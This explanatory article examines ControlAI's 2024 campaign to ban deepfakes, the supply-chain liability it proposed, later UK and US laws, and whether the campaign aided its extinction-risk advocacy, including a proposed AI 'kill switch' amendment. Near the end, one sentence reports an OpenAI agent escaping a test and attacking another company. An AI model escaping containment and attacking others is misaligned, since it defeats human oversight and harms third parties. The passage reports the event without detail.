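# ControlAI's 2024 campaign to ban deepfakes and its use in advocacy on AI extinction risk

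## What ControlAI proposed and who joined the campaign

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. It wants the ban because of extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. From December 2023 to June 2024, its public campaign was about deepfakes, which are AI-generated voices, images and videos that put real people into scenes they never agreed to. ControlAI wanted governments to make deepfakes illegal and to hold responsible the companies whose models and computers make them possible. Actors, artists, women's organisations and 64 UK legislators backed a ban. People who work on AI risk still disagree about whether campaigning on a present harm builds support for policy on extinction risk or draws effort and trust away from it.

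ControlAI was founded in October 2023, shortly before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, a profile of its founder and chief executive, bases the case for prohibiting superintelligence on experts' warnings of extinction. The organisation's first campaign opposed responsible scaling policies, the voluntary plans under which an AI company tests its models for dangerous abilities as it makes them more powerful. ControlAI thought these plans would let companies scale without limit, and its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* takes credit for keeping them out of the summit's communiqué. It then turned to the European Union's AI Act. Euronews (2023) reported that the governments of France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems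 on which other products run, and that the NGO Atomium had protested in an open letter. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* claims the defeat of that exemption as an achievement, though other groups also opposed it.

ControlAI then turned abruptly to deepfakes. Its press page lists headlines from October 2023 about a one-in-four chance that AI destroys civilisation, but the items from January to April 2024 are all about deepfakes.

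This is why some people have read the campaign as a wedge, meaning a popular issue that a group uses to introduce a less familiar cause. A poll that ControlAI commissioned from YouGov two months before the campaign gives this reading some support. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) placed deepfakes among the "short-term, non-existential risks" and reported that a ban on them was the most popular rule tested, at 86%, against 60% for preventing superintelligent AI. ControlAI therefore knew which of its causes the public liked best before it picked one. But a group that cared about deepfakes for their own sake would also want to know how popular a ban was, and none of the campaign's documents describes deepfakes as a route to something else. The wedge reading is an interpretation that is best tested against the policy itself.

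### The supply-chain proposal

The fullest statement of that policy is *Combatting deepfakes* (February 2024), by Miotti and his ControlAI colleague Akash Wasil. It defines a deepfake as a voice, image or video that AI generated without consent and that a reasonable person would mistake for real. ControlAI's earlier post, *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (31 January 2024), excluded satire, memes, parody and other innocuous manipulation. The campaign's policy page adds that actors could still license their likenesses. However, that page omits the reasonable-person test and defines deepfakes by their purpose, as fakes created for sexual imagery, fraud or misinformation. The difference matters for labelled fakes, as discussed below.

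Miotti and Wasil's main idea is that deepfakes have a supply chain, with few actors at the top and very many at the bottom. Model developers, at the top, are the handful of groups able to train a capable generator. Miotti and Wasil's examples include OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and Midjourney, along with specialist tools such as DeepFaceLab. Model providers make models available to users. They are often the developers themselves, but they also include forums that trade in pornographic deepfakes and code-hosting sites like GitHub. Compute providers, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, rent out the computing power needed to build and run models. Deepfake creators, at the bottom, are potentially billions of people, who need no programming skill.

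ControlAI argues that punishing creators alone will fail because there are too many of them, victims often never learn who they are, and nobody can recall software once a user has downloaded it. It says the effective place to act is higher up the supply chain, where a few identifiable companies make the decisions. It therefore proposes supply-chain liability, which would make everyone who makes a deepfake possible legally responsible.

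Anyone who creates or spreads a deepfake would face criminal penalties and civil suits. Developers would be liable for negligence unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps: removing the model's ability to produce sexual or fraudulent fakes or training it to refuse, demonstrating that users cannot easily get around these measures, and guaranteeing that the training data contain no illegal material. As a precedent, Miotti and Wasil cite satellite-navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that they cannot be used in weapons. To support the data requirement, they point to LAION-5B, a large public image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. The organisation responsible withdrew the collection after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, but no law had required the organisation to check for such material.

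Model providers and compute providers would have to monitor use, detect people trying to make deepfakes and cut them off. This duty is modeled on banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their clients are and report suspicious transactions. Providers might also have to offer models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to the provider's servers and get results back without holding a copy of the model. OpenAI offered its image generator DALL-E this way, so it could log requests, filter them and close accounts. DeepFaceLab's users, by contrast, download the tool, so its makers can't control how they use it.

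Miotti and Wasil deliberately chose a negligence standard. The UK's Criminal Justice Bill, then before Parliament, would have covered suppliers of tools for making intimate deepfakes, but the two thought prosecutors might have to prove intent, and a supplier could always claim to be serving people who edit pictures of themselves. Under a negligence standard, the supplier's stated purpose matters much less than what it did to prevent abuse.

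Miotti and Wasil use the New Hampshire robocall as an example. In January 2024, voters in the state's presidential primary received calls in an imitation of Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. As Miotti and Wasil read the law at the time, the creator, if found, might have faced charges under federal election-fraud statutes. The companies whose services produced the voice faced no legal consequences and had no reason to change anything. Under the proposal, the creator would be criminally and civilly liable, and a provider that had neglected to verify or monitor its users could also be sued. The prospect of such suits would push providers to screen requests and keep records that let them trace fakes.

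Miotti and Wasil write that malicious users would be able to reach the technology only through APIs, but they have already conceded that downloaded software cannot be recalled. A caller with an old voice-cloning program on a laptop would face only the criminal penalty, and only if someone found them. The proposal would work better against future models, but only if developers stopped releasing them for download. That would be a large change to how AI companies distribute their work, and Miotti and Wasil do not discuss how it would hurt legitimate users of open models.

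On free speech, Miotti and Wasil answer that American law already limits some expression through copyright and defamation, and that courts have worked out exceptions to both. They cite *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court held that a public official suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth, and *Hustler v. Falwell*, which extended protection to parody. Both decisions favoured the publisher, so they are good evidence that a deepfake law would need generous exceptions but weaker evidence that a broad ban would survive in court. Miotti and Wasil suggest the NO AI FRAUD Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, as a possible template. Under it, a judge would weigh the harm against factors such as whether the use is transformative or comments on a public matter.

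Miotti and Wasil raise two objections to watermarking, the practice of embedding a detectable signal in AI-generated material. First, a label does not help a woman in a fake pornographic video, because she is humiliated whether or not viewers know it is fake. Second, a Harvard team had shown that a determined attacker can remove watermarks. Miotti and Wasil conclude that robust watermarking is impossible, and ControlAI is just as blunt on its public campaign page, but the passage they quote from the Harvard researchers says only that such schemes will "likely" fail. The point about labels is stronger, but it fits poorly with their own definition of a deepfake. If a video opens with a clear notice that it is synthetic, a reasonable person would presumably not mistake it for real, so it would not count as a deepfake. The purpose-based definition on the policy page avoids this problem.

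### Duties that would also serve extinction-risk policy

Four months before the deepfake paper, Miotti (2023) wrote *Taking control*, which addressed the governments gathering at Bletchley about the risk of extinction. The deepfake paper cites it as joint work with Wasil, so the two texts can fairly be compared. *Taking control* makes three main proposals. Governments would prohibit training any AI system using more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Only a single multinational institution, which Miotti calls MAGIC, would be allowed to exceed that cap. Below the cap but above a lower danger threshold, a company would have to produce positive evidence of safety before proceeding.

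Like that last rule, the deepfake proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer. In *Taking control*, Miotti criticizes responsible scaling policies mainly for presuming a system safe until an auditor proves otherwise. A law that made image-model developers show that their safeguards worked, and pay when those safeguards failed, would establish the opposite presumption in a part of the industry where few voters would object.

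The API requirement has an even closer counterpart in *Taking control*, which includes an emergency "kill switch" that lets a government tell a developer or compute provider to stop a training run or withdraw API access to a model. This can work only if the model is on servers that somebody controls, because nobody can withdraw access to copies already in circulation.

To enforce a compute cap, a government must know who is renting large amounts of hardware and for what. In support of their know-your-customer duty, Miotti and Wasil cite a 2023 paper by Egan and Heim, which designed such a scheme for frontier AI (the most capable systems), not for fake images. This duty is also the one that fits deepfakes least well. Miotti and Wasil themselves say that running a model takes far less computing power than training one and that a creator can do it on local hardware, so checks at a cloud company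 would miss many of the people they are meant to catch. They do give one case where the checks would have helped. Civitai, a company whose dataset included child sexual abuse material, ran on rented computing power and lost it only after outside researchers had found the material. Even so, a law designed only for deepfakes might have left out compute providers, and ControlAI's own post of 31 January did not name them.

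However, the deepfake paper contains no compute cap, no licence for training and no international body. Its duties cover what a model produces, not how much computation went into it, so a company could meet all of them and still build superintelligence. At most, the proposal would have set precedents and created some administrative structures.

In their conclusion, Miotti and Wasil call deepfakes one of the first clear cases in which rapid gains in AI capability threaten society. They expect more such cases and urge policymakers to set up "guardrails and processes" that will keep protecting people as the threats from AI change. In the same paragraph, they cite their two papers on extinction risk as examples of the other policies that will be needed. The word "extinction" appears in their paper only in the reference list. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, the short text that legislators endorsed,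 does not use the word and says that most AI-generated media is beneficial.

The authors saw the connection between the deepfake and superintelligence proposals and published it where a policy specialist would find it but a busy member of parliament probably would not. It is harder to say whether the connection was their reason for campaigning. Someone who believes that AI companies should be responsible for what they release would propose much the same duties for deepfakes and superintelligence, without using either as cover for the other. The duty on compute providers favours the view that the deepfake campaign was a wedge for rules on superintelligence, but only slightly, given Civitai.

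### The coalition and the open letter

Most of ControlAI's allies had no stake in that question. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on advanced AI development, says on its project page *Combatting Deepfakes* that it launched the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in February 2024. Its partners included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Equality Now, the children's charity Plan International and Encode Justice, a student movement. Cumming (2024) announced in *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign* that the singer and the artists' group had joined that August, after ControlAI's own campaign had ended. Lennox's statement is about sexual abuse of women and girls and the technology companies that enable it.

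In *Campaign against Deepfakes*, a summary of its work, ControlAI says that it "spearheaded" this coalition, whose members it describes as "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". This is hard to reconcile fully with the institute's account, which lists ControlAI as a supporter. Heikkilä (2024), in *Bans on deepfakes take us only so far*, reported the launch and named the institute, SAG-AFTRA and Encode Justice. But ControlAI had been campaigning since December, and the two organisations' pages share whole sentences, including the claim that governments must ban deepfakes "at every stage of production and distribution". Perhaps ControlAI supplied much of the policy and the institute the public launch, but the shared wording cannot establish who wrote it.

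Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised an open letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), and published it the same week, on 21 February. Tong, reporting for Reuters, counted over 400 signatories that morning, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the psychologist Steven Pinker and two former presidents of Estonia. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) put the number above 850, and the total eventually reached 1,655. The letter has the same title as ControlAI's post of three weeks earlier and repeats some of its phrases almost word for word, so Critch probably worked from that post or from a common draft.

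People concerned with extinction also had ties to this letter. Verdict named the Center for AI Safety, which had published the best-known statement on extinction risk the year before, among the letter's supporting organisations. The website that hosts the letter belongs to a company funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longstanding donor to work on AI risk. Critch was also more open about this context than ControlAI had been with legislators. The letter begins with experts' warnings that AI could do significant harm to humanity before turning to deepfakes, and it states that signatories may have different reasons for signing.

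Its demands overlap with ControlAI's without matching them:

| | ControlAI, 31 January | Miotti and Wasil, February | *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, 21 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators and spreaders | Crime; victims can sue | Crime; victims can sue | Criminal penalties for those who act knowingly, and only for "harmful" deepfakes |
| Developers | Liable unless they show reasonable precautions | Liable for negligence | Liable if their precautions are too easy to circumvent |
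| Those who supply access to models | Liable unless they show reasonable efforts | Liable for negligence; monitoring and API access | Same duty as developers, for software distributors |
| Compute providers | Not named | Liable for negligence; customer checks | Not named |
| Sexual images of fictional children | No separate rule | No separate rule | Full criminalisation |

The letter's definition is wider in one respect, because it includes "grossly misleading" fakes even if the person shown has consented. The letter also recommends cameras that put a cryptographic seal on genuine photographs, so that viewers can verify what is real instead of trying to detect what is fake. ControlAI's texts don't mention this measure.

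ControlAI describes the coalition as backing its policies, but its allies largely did not take up its call for compute providers to check their customers, the duty with the most obvious use against superintelligence. The signatories of Critch's letter did not ask for such checks at cloud companies. When the Future of Life Institute (2024) described the coalition's demands that October, it named developers and deployers, the companies that make and distribute the models, which the allies did want to hold liable.

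## What became of the laws and of the legislators who signed

Since 2024, British law has moved towards ControlAI's position on people who make sexual deepfakes, but has changed much less for the companies further up the supply chain. On 16 April 2024, four months into the campaign, the government announced that it would criminalise creating a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent. Sharing one was already illegal under the Online Safety Act. The government added the offence to its Criminal Justice Bill, but the prime minister called a July election before Parliament had passed the bill, and it lapsed.

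Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer who had signed ControlAI's statement, revived the offence in the House of Lords that September by introducing her own bill. The new Labour government then put a version of it into the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. The Act makes it a crime to create such an image or to ask someone else to do so. The offence in the Act depends on consent, whereas the 2024 draft had depended partly on the creator's motive, such as wanting to humiliate the victim.

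The government was slow to bring the offence into force and sped up only after a scandal in January 2026, when users of X flooded the platform with sexualised images of real women and of children, made with its chatbot Grok. PYMNTS's *UK Vows Further Steps to Crack Down on Deepfake ‘Nudification’ Apps* (2026) reported that the media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, and that within hours the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs the offence would take effect that week. Kendall also promised to amend the Crime and Policing Bill to ban companies from supplying tools designed to make intimate images without consent. She said this would target the problem "at its source", an approach close to the one ControlAI had argued for two years earlier.

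The promised offence, however, would probably not cover Grok, because it applies only to products made for "nudification" and Grok is a general-purpose product. That February, 48 MPs pointed out this gap in a letter to Kendall, which TheyWorkForYou published as *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026). The letter cites an estimate that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The MPs wanted developers to test for such risks before launch. Miotti and Wasil had seen much the same loophole in the Criminal Justice Bill, which is why they preferred a negligence standard.

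In the United States, the main federal law on deepfakes is the Take It Down Act of May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. It does not punish someone who makes a fake and keeps it private. The NO AI FRAUD Act, a bill that Miotti and Wasil had suggested as a template, lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

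| Link in the supply chain | UK | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | Criminal liability for intimate deepfakes | No general offence of creation |
| People who share fakes | Criminal liability for intimate deepfakes | Criminal liability for intimate deepfakes |
| Platforms that host fakes | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, for breaching the Online Safety Act | Must remove intimate images on request |
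| Developers and model providers | Offence promised in January 2026 for tools designed to make intimate images; general-purpose models outside it | No duty under the Take It Down Act |
| Compute providers | No duty under the deepfake offences | No duty under the Take It Down Act |

These laws are also narrower than ControlAI's proposal because they cover only intimate deepfakes. Someone who clones a politician's voice or impersonates a company director on a video call may be guilty of fraud or an election offence, but neither country's intimate-image law applies.

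It is hard to say how much ControlAI influenced any of this. Neither PYMNTS nor the MPs' letter mentions the organisation, and both connect the 2026 measures to Grok. ControlAI is more likely to have influenced the April 2024 announcement, which came in the middle of its campaign, and it lists the government's press release on its press page. But that page also lists a *Guardian* report from March 2024 that Labour was considering a ban on nudification tools, so the idea was already circulating in both main parties. Two signatories, Baroness Owen and Jess Phillips, later had some power over the law, Phillips as the minister responsible for violence against women and girls. Both had their own reasons to care about sexual deepfakes, which may be why ControlAI found them.

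ControlAI also lists a Scottish Parliament motion of 29 February 2024 that endorsed its campaign. Any member of that parliament can lodge a motion, and most motions never come to a vote. This one changed no law, but it is a sign that ControlAI had won over at least one member.

### The same names on two lists

The legislators' signatures are more useful than the laws for judging whether the campaign helped ControlAI's work on extinction risk, because ControlAI later asked legislators to sign a second statement about that risk. It cites warnings of extinction from AI scientists and company heads, says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. If the deepfake campaign built support for this cause, many of its signatories should also have signed the second statement.

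By mid-May 2026, 22 of the 63 people who signed the deepfake statement (35%) had gone on to sign the superintelligence statement, which then had 120 distinct names. The 22 were ten MPs, seven peers and five members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI counts 64 signatories to the deepfake statement, but it lists only 63 distinct names.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) estimated that 8.9% of all UK parliamentarians had signed it. That is probably too high, because it implies a total of about 1,400 legislators. The Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures together have more than 1,700 members, which would make the share about 7%. Deepfake signatories were thus four or five times as likely to sign as the average legislator.

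The 35% figure also understates the rate of re-signing, because 14 of the 63 left the Commons at the 2024 election without moving to another legislature and were no longer legislators who could be asked. Of the remaining 49, 45% signed again. A few of the 49, including Phillips, had become ministers, who cannot easily endorse a campaign for a policy the government has not adopted.

Most of ControlAI's support on extinction risk did not come from its deepfake list. The 22 repeat signatories are only 18% of the superintelligence list. The other 98 people had not signed the deepfake statement, though some of them could not have, because they entered Parliament after the first campaign ended.

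None of this shows that signing the first statement caused anyone to sign the second. Legislators chose whether to sign, and a person who worries about one AI risk may well worry about another without ControlAI's help. Lord Clement-Jones had chaired a Lords committee on AI years before, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, had long worked on nuclear risk, so one would expect to find them on both lists. A proper test would compare the signatories with legislators who cared just as much about deepfakes but whom ControlAI had not recruited in 2024.

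The letter about Grok provides a rough version of that group. Of its 48 signatories, 39 had not signed ControlAI's deepfake statement.

| Group | Signed the superintelligence statement |
|---|---|
| All MPs | 44 of 650 (7%) |
| MPs who signed the Grok letter but not the deepfake statement | 9 of 39 (23%) |
| Sitting MPs who signed the deepfake statement | 10 of 27 (37%) |

MPs who were worried about sexual deepfakes but had never joined the campaign were about three times as likely as the average MP to sign the superintelligence statement. This suggests that much of the overlap comes from a shared interest in regulating AI. The rest of the gap, between 23% and 37%, could be an effect of the earlier campaign, but with groups this small it could easily be chance. The Grok signatories are also an imperfect comparison group. Their letter asks for legislation on AI in general, and ControlAI might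 already have briefed some of them, since it had been lobbying Parliament about superintelligence for over a year by then.

### Did ControlAI start from nothing?

The lobbying is part of ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, a strategy of briefing legislators in person about superintelligence and extinction risk and then asking each for public support. ControlAI says it began its UK briefings in November 2024 and has briefed over 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office.

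lgonza and the co-author give the most detailed account of the results. They published it on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They declare this conflict of interest openly. It matters because some of their data came from ControlAI itself and because they conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding.

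By their count, 125 legislators signed in 16 months, from December 2024 to early May 2026, with about three staff working on UK lobbying. That is roughly 94 signatures a year, or 31 per staff member. About 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The evaluation compares this record with those of eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, a small group promoting a climate and nature bill, won over about 45 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask collected 412 MPs' signatures over three and a half years and ended with the Climate Change Act.

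Those three are useful comparisons. Others on the list are less useful because a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge recruited local councillors and Greenpeace's campaign collected promises from voters. The campaigns also asked for very different things. The Big Ask asked MPs to add their names to a parliamentary motion, which carries little risk, and the evaluation treats ControlAI's statement as a bigger commitment. That seems fair because the statement mentions extinction, though it endorses no particular bill and does not define "binding regulation".

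The evaluation's claim that ControlAI began with "0 parliamentary contacts and no insider help whatsoever" is very hard to believe if taken literally. Six months before the briefings started, ControlAI had finished a campaign that dozens of legislators had publicly endorsed, and it had offered MPs a draft amendment and a full draft bill on the campaign's page. Twenty-two of those legislators later appeared on the second list.

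The two could still be consistent. "Contacts" might mean people who already supported action on extinction risk, and the number of those could well have been zero. Signing the deepfake statement took only a short email, so some signatories may never have met anyone from ControlAI. The staff who knew the signatories might have left. Or the new team might have ignored the old list and written to everyone afresh, which would be an odd way to run a lobbying campaign but would fit the evaluation's description of "cold outreach". lgonza and the co-author do not mention the deepfake campaign, so readers cannot tell which explanation they had in mind.

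The evaluation's figures are consistent with some of the 125 signatories being old contacts. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and if 48.5% of them produced a signature, they account for about 78 signatories. The evaluation attributes another five to ten to emails from members of the public, which leaves about 40 who signed by some other route. Some of these may have signed by email or at the start of a meeting, since the conversion rate excludes both. People who had already endorsed one ControlAI statement would have been easy to recruit this way, though the evaluation does not say whether they were.

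Even so, old contacts cannot explain most of the result. Without the 22 repeat names, ControlAI would still have recruited about 77 legislators a year, well ahead of Zero Hour but behind the People's Pledge. The broader claim, that ControlAI had none of the other campaigns' advantages, is weaker. The evaluation counts public opinion as an advantage for the People's Pledge because 61% of people already favoured a referendum, but ControlAI's own 2023 poll found that 60% favoured preventing superintelligent AI. Europe was a far more familiar subject, though, and voters may have held their views on it more firmly.

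The deepfake campaign gathered its 63 names in six or seven months, or about nine or ten a month, only slightly faster than the superintelligence campaign's average of about eight. The poll had made a deepfake ban look much easier to win support for. ControlAI may have had more staff and experience the second time, so the comparison is rough, but it is some evidence against the idea that legislators needed a familiar issue before they would listen to an unfamiliar one.

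### The shutdown amendment

The first attempt to turn these signatures into law was NC12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed on 18 March 2026. The bill sets security duties for essential services and data centres. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the organisation worked with Sobel on the amendment. Sobel and three of his eleven co-sponsors (John McDonnell, Dawn Butler and Ben Lake) had signed the deepfake statement. All four had also signed the superintelligence statement, as had five other co-sponsors.

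UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let the government make regulations allowing a minister to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that someone or something had compromised an important computer network, that an AI system in a data centre had helped to cause this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey such an order and rehearse using it, and failing to do so would be a crime.

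This amendment comes directly from the "kill switch" in Miotti's *Taking control*, and it imposes a kind of duty on data centres that deepfake law never did. ControlAI says the amendment could also have put the first definition of superintelligence into law. That overstates it a little, because the word appears only in a list of dangers that the minister would have to cover in a report every six months.

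MPs debated NC12 on 16 June 2026 in a large group of amendments. Sobel spoke in the debate, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records, but the Commons never voted on NC12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists three votes that day, all on other amendments and all lost. The bill then passed and went to the Lords without Sobel's clause.

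Lord Clement-Jones, another signatory of both statements, then tried again there. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that he wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems and data centres, which he called a "vital safety net". The government refused within days. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue* (Lloyd, 2026) quoted the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". The Cabinet Office reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it was still available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). ControlAI had made a similar point about downloaded deepfake software.

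On 19 October the government proposed its own clause for the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. On this reading, a developer could come under the bill merely because a British energy company used its model.

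If Smith is right, the clause would give ministers a power over general-purpose developers that Britain's deepfake offences do not. ControlAI's supporters had kept AI in the debate on this bill for seven months, so they may have had some influence. But the government had other reasons to act. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) described the alarm in London that July after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked another company. By then the new prime minister had given the AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings.

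## The dispute over honesty and effectiveness on LessWrong and the EA Forum

People who work on AI risk wrote little about the deepfake campaign while it ran. The main dispute came in February 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety. Gabriel Alfour had published a post defending the Direct Institutional Plan, which he devised, and some commenters brought up deepfakes.

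Participants in the dispute conflated three separate questions: whether the campaign was honest, whether a deepfake ban is good policy, and whether such campaigns help to pass laws on extinction risk. Someone could think that ControlAI exaggerated and still want the ban, or support the ban and think the campaign did nothing to prevent extinction.

### Alfour's argument for talking about extinction directly

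In Alfour's experience, most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, so the obstacle is ignorance rather than disbelief. He divides advocacy into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. ControlAI gets attention with advertisements and cold emails, then informs politicians in briefings. It mostly skips persuasion, which Alfour considers the easiest step because people already want to stay alive.

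Alfour thinks other AI policy organisations treat persuasion as the hard part and worry about looking respectable and about the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians think they can publicly support without losing credibility. He says that before the briefings began, experts warned ControlAI that extinction was too far outside that window, and some recommended "current issues" instead. He replies that 112 UK lawmakers have since backed ControlAI's statement.

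The underlying problem, according to Alfour, is "The Spectre", his name for the AI safety community's habit of finding clever reasons to do something other than tell people about extinction risk. The alternatives include technical research, testing models for companies, and awareness campaigns that leave out extinction because that is easier. Alfour grants that each can be defended on its own terms, but argues that together they left the public and politicians uninformed for about ten years.

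The deepfake campaign fits this description well, and Alfour does not exempt it. He writes that ControlAI ran its early short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise" and only later raised money for sustained work on superintelligence. He also says its "traditional methods" had unclear results. In the comments, he said this passage was about not running more campaigns like the deepfake one, although the remark could be read as covering only the months after that campaign.

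Alfour's remark about funding is the nearest thing to a stated motive from anyone close to ControlAI's leadership, and it doesn't fit the wedge reading very well. He doesn't mention using deepfakes to prepare legislators for superintelligence. He may have meant that a popular campaign would give a new organisation something to show donors, or just that ControlAI could not yet afford a longer one. He was also writing 20 months after the campaign ended, in a post arguing that what came next was better.

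Before the deepfake campaign began, Alfour and Connor Leahy, who now leads ControlAI's work in the United States, wrote the 2023 essay *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*. It accused people of lying when they hid their real views on AI to seem reasonable. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that many people had a better reason for not calling for a pause. He doubted that pausing only the training of larger models would help much. He thought a pause on hardware might, but it would mean asking chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down. He saw no simple demand to make, because working out which pause would beat well-run responsible scaling policies was a hard technical problem.

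Greenblatt's defence does not apply to the deepfake campaign, because ControlAI did have a simple demand on extinction risk. Miotti had published it in *Taking control* two months earlier.

### Whether the campaign was honest

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, called the campaign page misleading. He said it made deepfakes seem a much bigger problem than they are, used "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and relied on mood instead of argument. He guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and mainly wanted to slow AI down.

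Alfour replied that the page did contain arguments, in language suited to the public. ControlAI warns there that anyone with internet access can make a deepfake of anyone else from one photo or a ten-second voice clip. Alfour took this to mean that deepfakes make scams easier, that private individuals are vulnerable too, and that fakes will be everywhere once capable models are public. He added that most people find non-consensual pornography abhorrent, and that the full case was in the report. He asked which passages exaggerated the problem, since Habryka had not named any.

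ControlAI's post *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* says that deepfake sexual content grew by over 400% and deepfake fraud by 3,000% between 2022 and 2023. It gives no source for either figure, but Miotti and Wasil attribute the first to Home Security Heroes and the second to Onfido.

Euronews reported that analysts at Home Security Heroes, a website about protection from identity fraud, had studied 95,820 deepfake videos. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* gives the site's headline growth figure as a 550% rise since 2019, when another company had counted 14,678. That averages about 60% a year. If the total had grown by 400% in the last year alone, it would have grown by only about 30% over the previous three. The 400% may refer to newly made videos, which can increase much faster than the total, but ControlAI does not explain this.

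An independent researcher's count showed slower growth than ControlAI's figure. WIRED's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) reported that users had uploaded 113,000 videos to 35 websites in the first nine months of 2023, against 73,000 in all of 2022. That is a rise of about 54%, or roughly a doubling if uploads continued at the same pace to the end of the year. If this count is right, ControlAI's figure exaggerated the growth. But the researcher also found at least 244,625 videos in total, so Home Security Heroes, the source of ControlAI's figure, may have missed more than half of them.

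The fraud figure is weaker. Onfido, which sells identity checks, announced the 31-fold rise alongside a new laboratory for defending against such attacks (Onfido, 2023). It drew the data from its own clients and did not give the number of deepfakes it found in the announcement, so the rise may have started from a very small number. TNW's *Deepfake fraud attempts are up 3000% in 2023* (2023) made clear that Onfido was counting attempts, many of them crude face-swaps meant to get past automated checks. ControlAI called this rise in attempts an increase in fraud, and some of the fakes would be too crude to meet ControlAI's own definition of a deepfake.

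Advanced Television's *Research* (2023) reported that Sumsub, another company that sells identity checks, found a tenfold rise over the same two years. That is about a third of the increase Onfido reported.

Habryka was therefore right to distrust the statistics. It is less clear that ControlAI cherry-picked them, which would require that it knew of the lower figures and chose not to use them. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) notes that evidence on the creation of deepfakes was limited to news and industry reports, so ControlAI had few good sources to choose from.

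His claim that ControlAI exaggerated the harm itself is harder to accept for sexual deepfakes. Miotti and Wasil describe a New Jersey high school where over 30 girls learned in October 2023 that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that the main US tipline for child sexual exploitation received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. Better detection may explain some of this 14-fold increase, but probably not all of it.

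Habryka's view of ControlAI's motive was a guess, and he presented it as one. ControlAI's leaders plainly cared more about extinction, but they may also have cared about deepfakes.

Alfour's own standard poses a more serious problem for the campaign. He wrote in the comments that many people consider it dishonest to believe in extinction risk and work in AI policy without making that belief abundantly clear. The statement that ControlAI asked legislators to sign in 2024 did not mention extinction.

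Miotti later answered a similar charge, that ControlAI's leaders had been deceptive and had conflated extinction with other issues. He said that Habryka had been making vague accusations for years, and he listed public statements about extinction going back to 2023, including a speech by Leahy in the House of Lords. The list is good evidence that ControlAI never kept its main concern secret. However, it has no dated entries between October 2023 and October 2024, a period that includes the whole deepfake campaign. Miotti presented the list only as examples, so he may have omitted statements from that period. Still, a legislator who first heard of ControlAI in early 2024 could easily have taken it for an organisation concerned with deepfakes.

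### Whether a ban is good policy

Habryka also claimed that, extinction risk aside, substantial regulation of AI because of deepfakes would obviously fail a cost-benefit test, and he offered to make the case. Alfour told him to go ahead and pointed out that Habryka had never sent him such an argument. Neither set out the costs and benefits in the thread.

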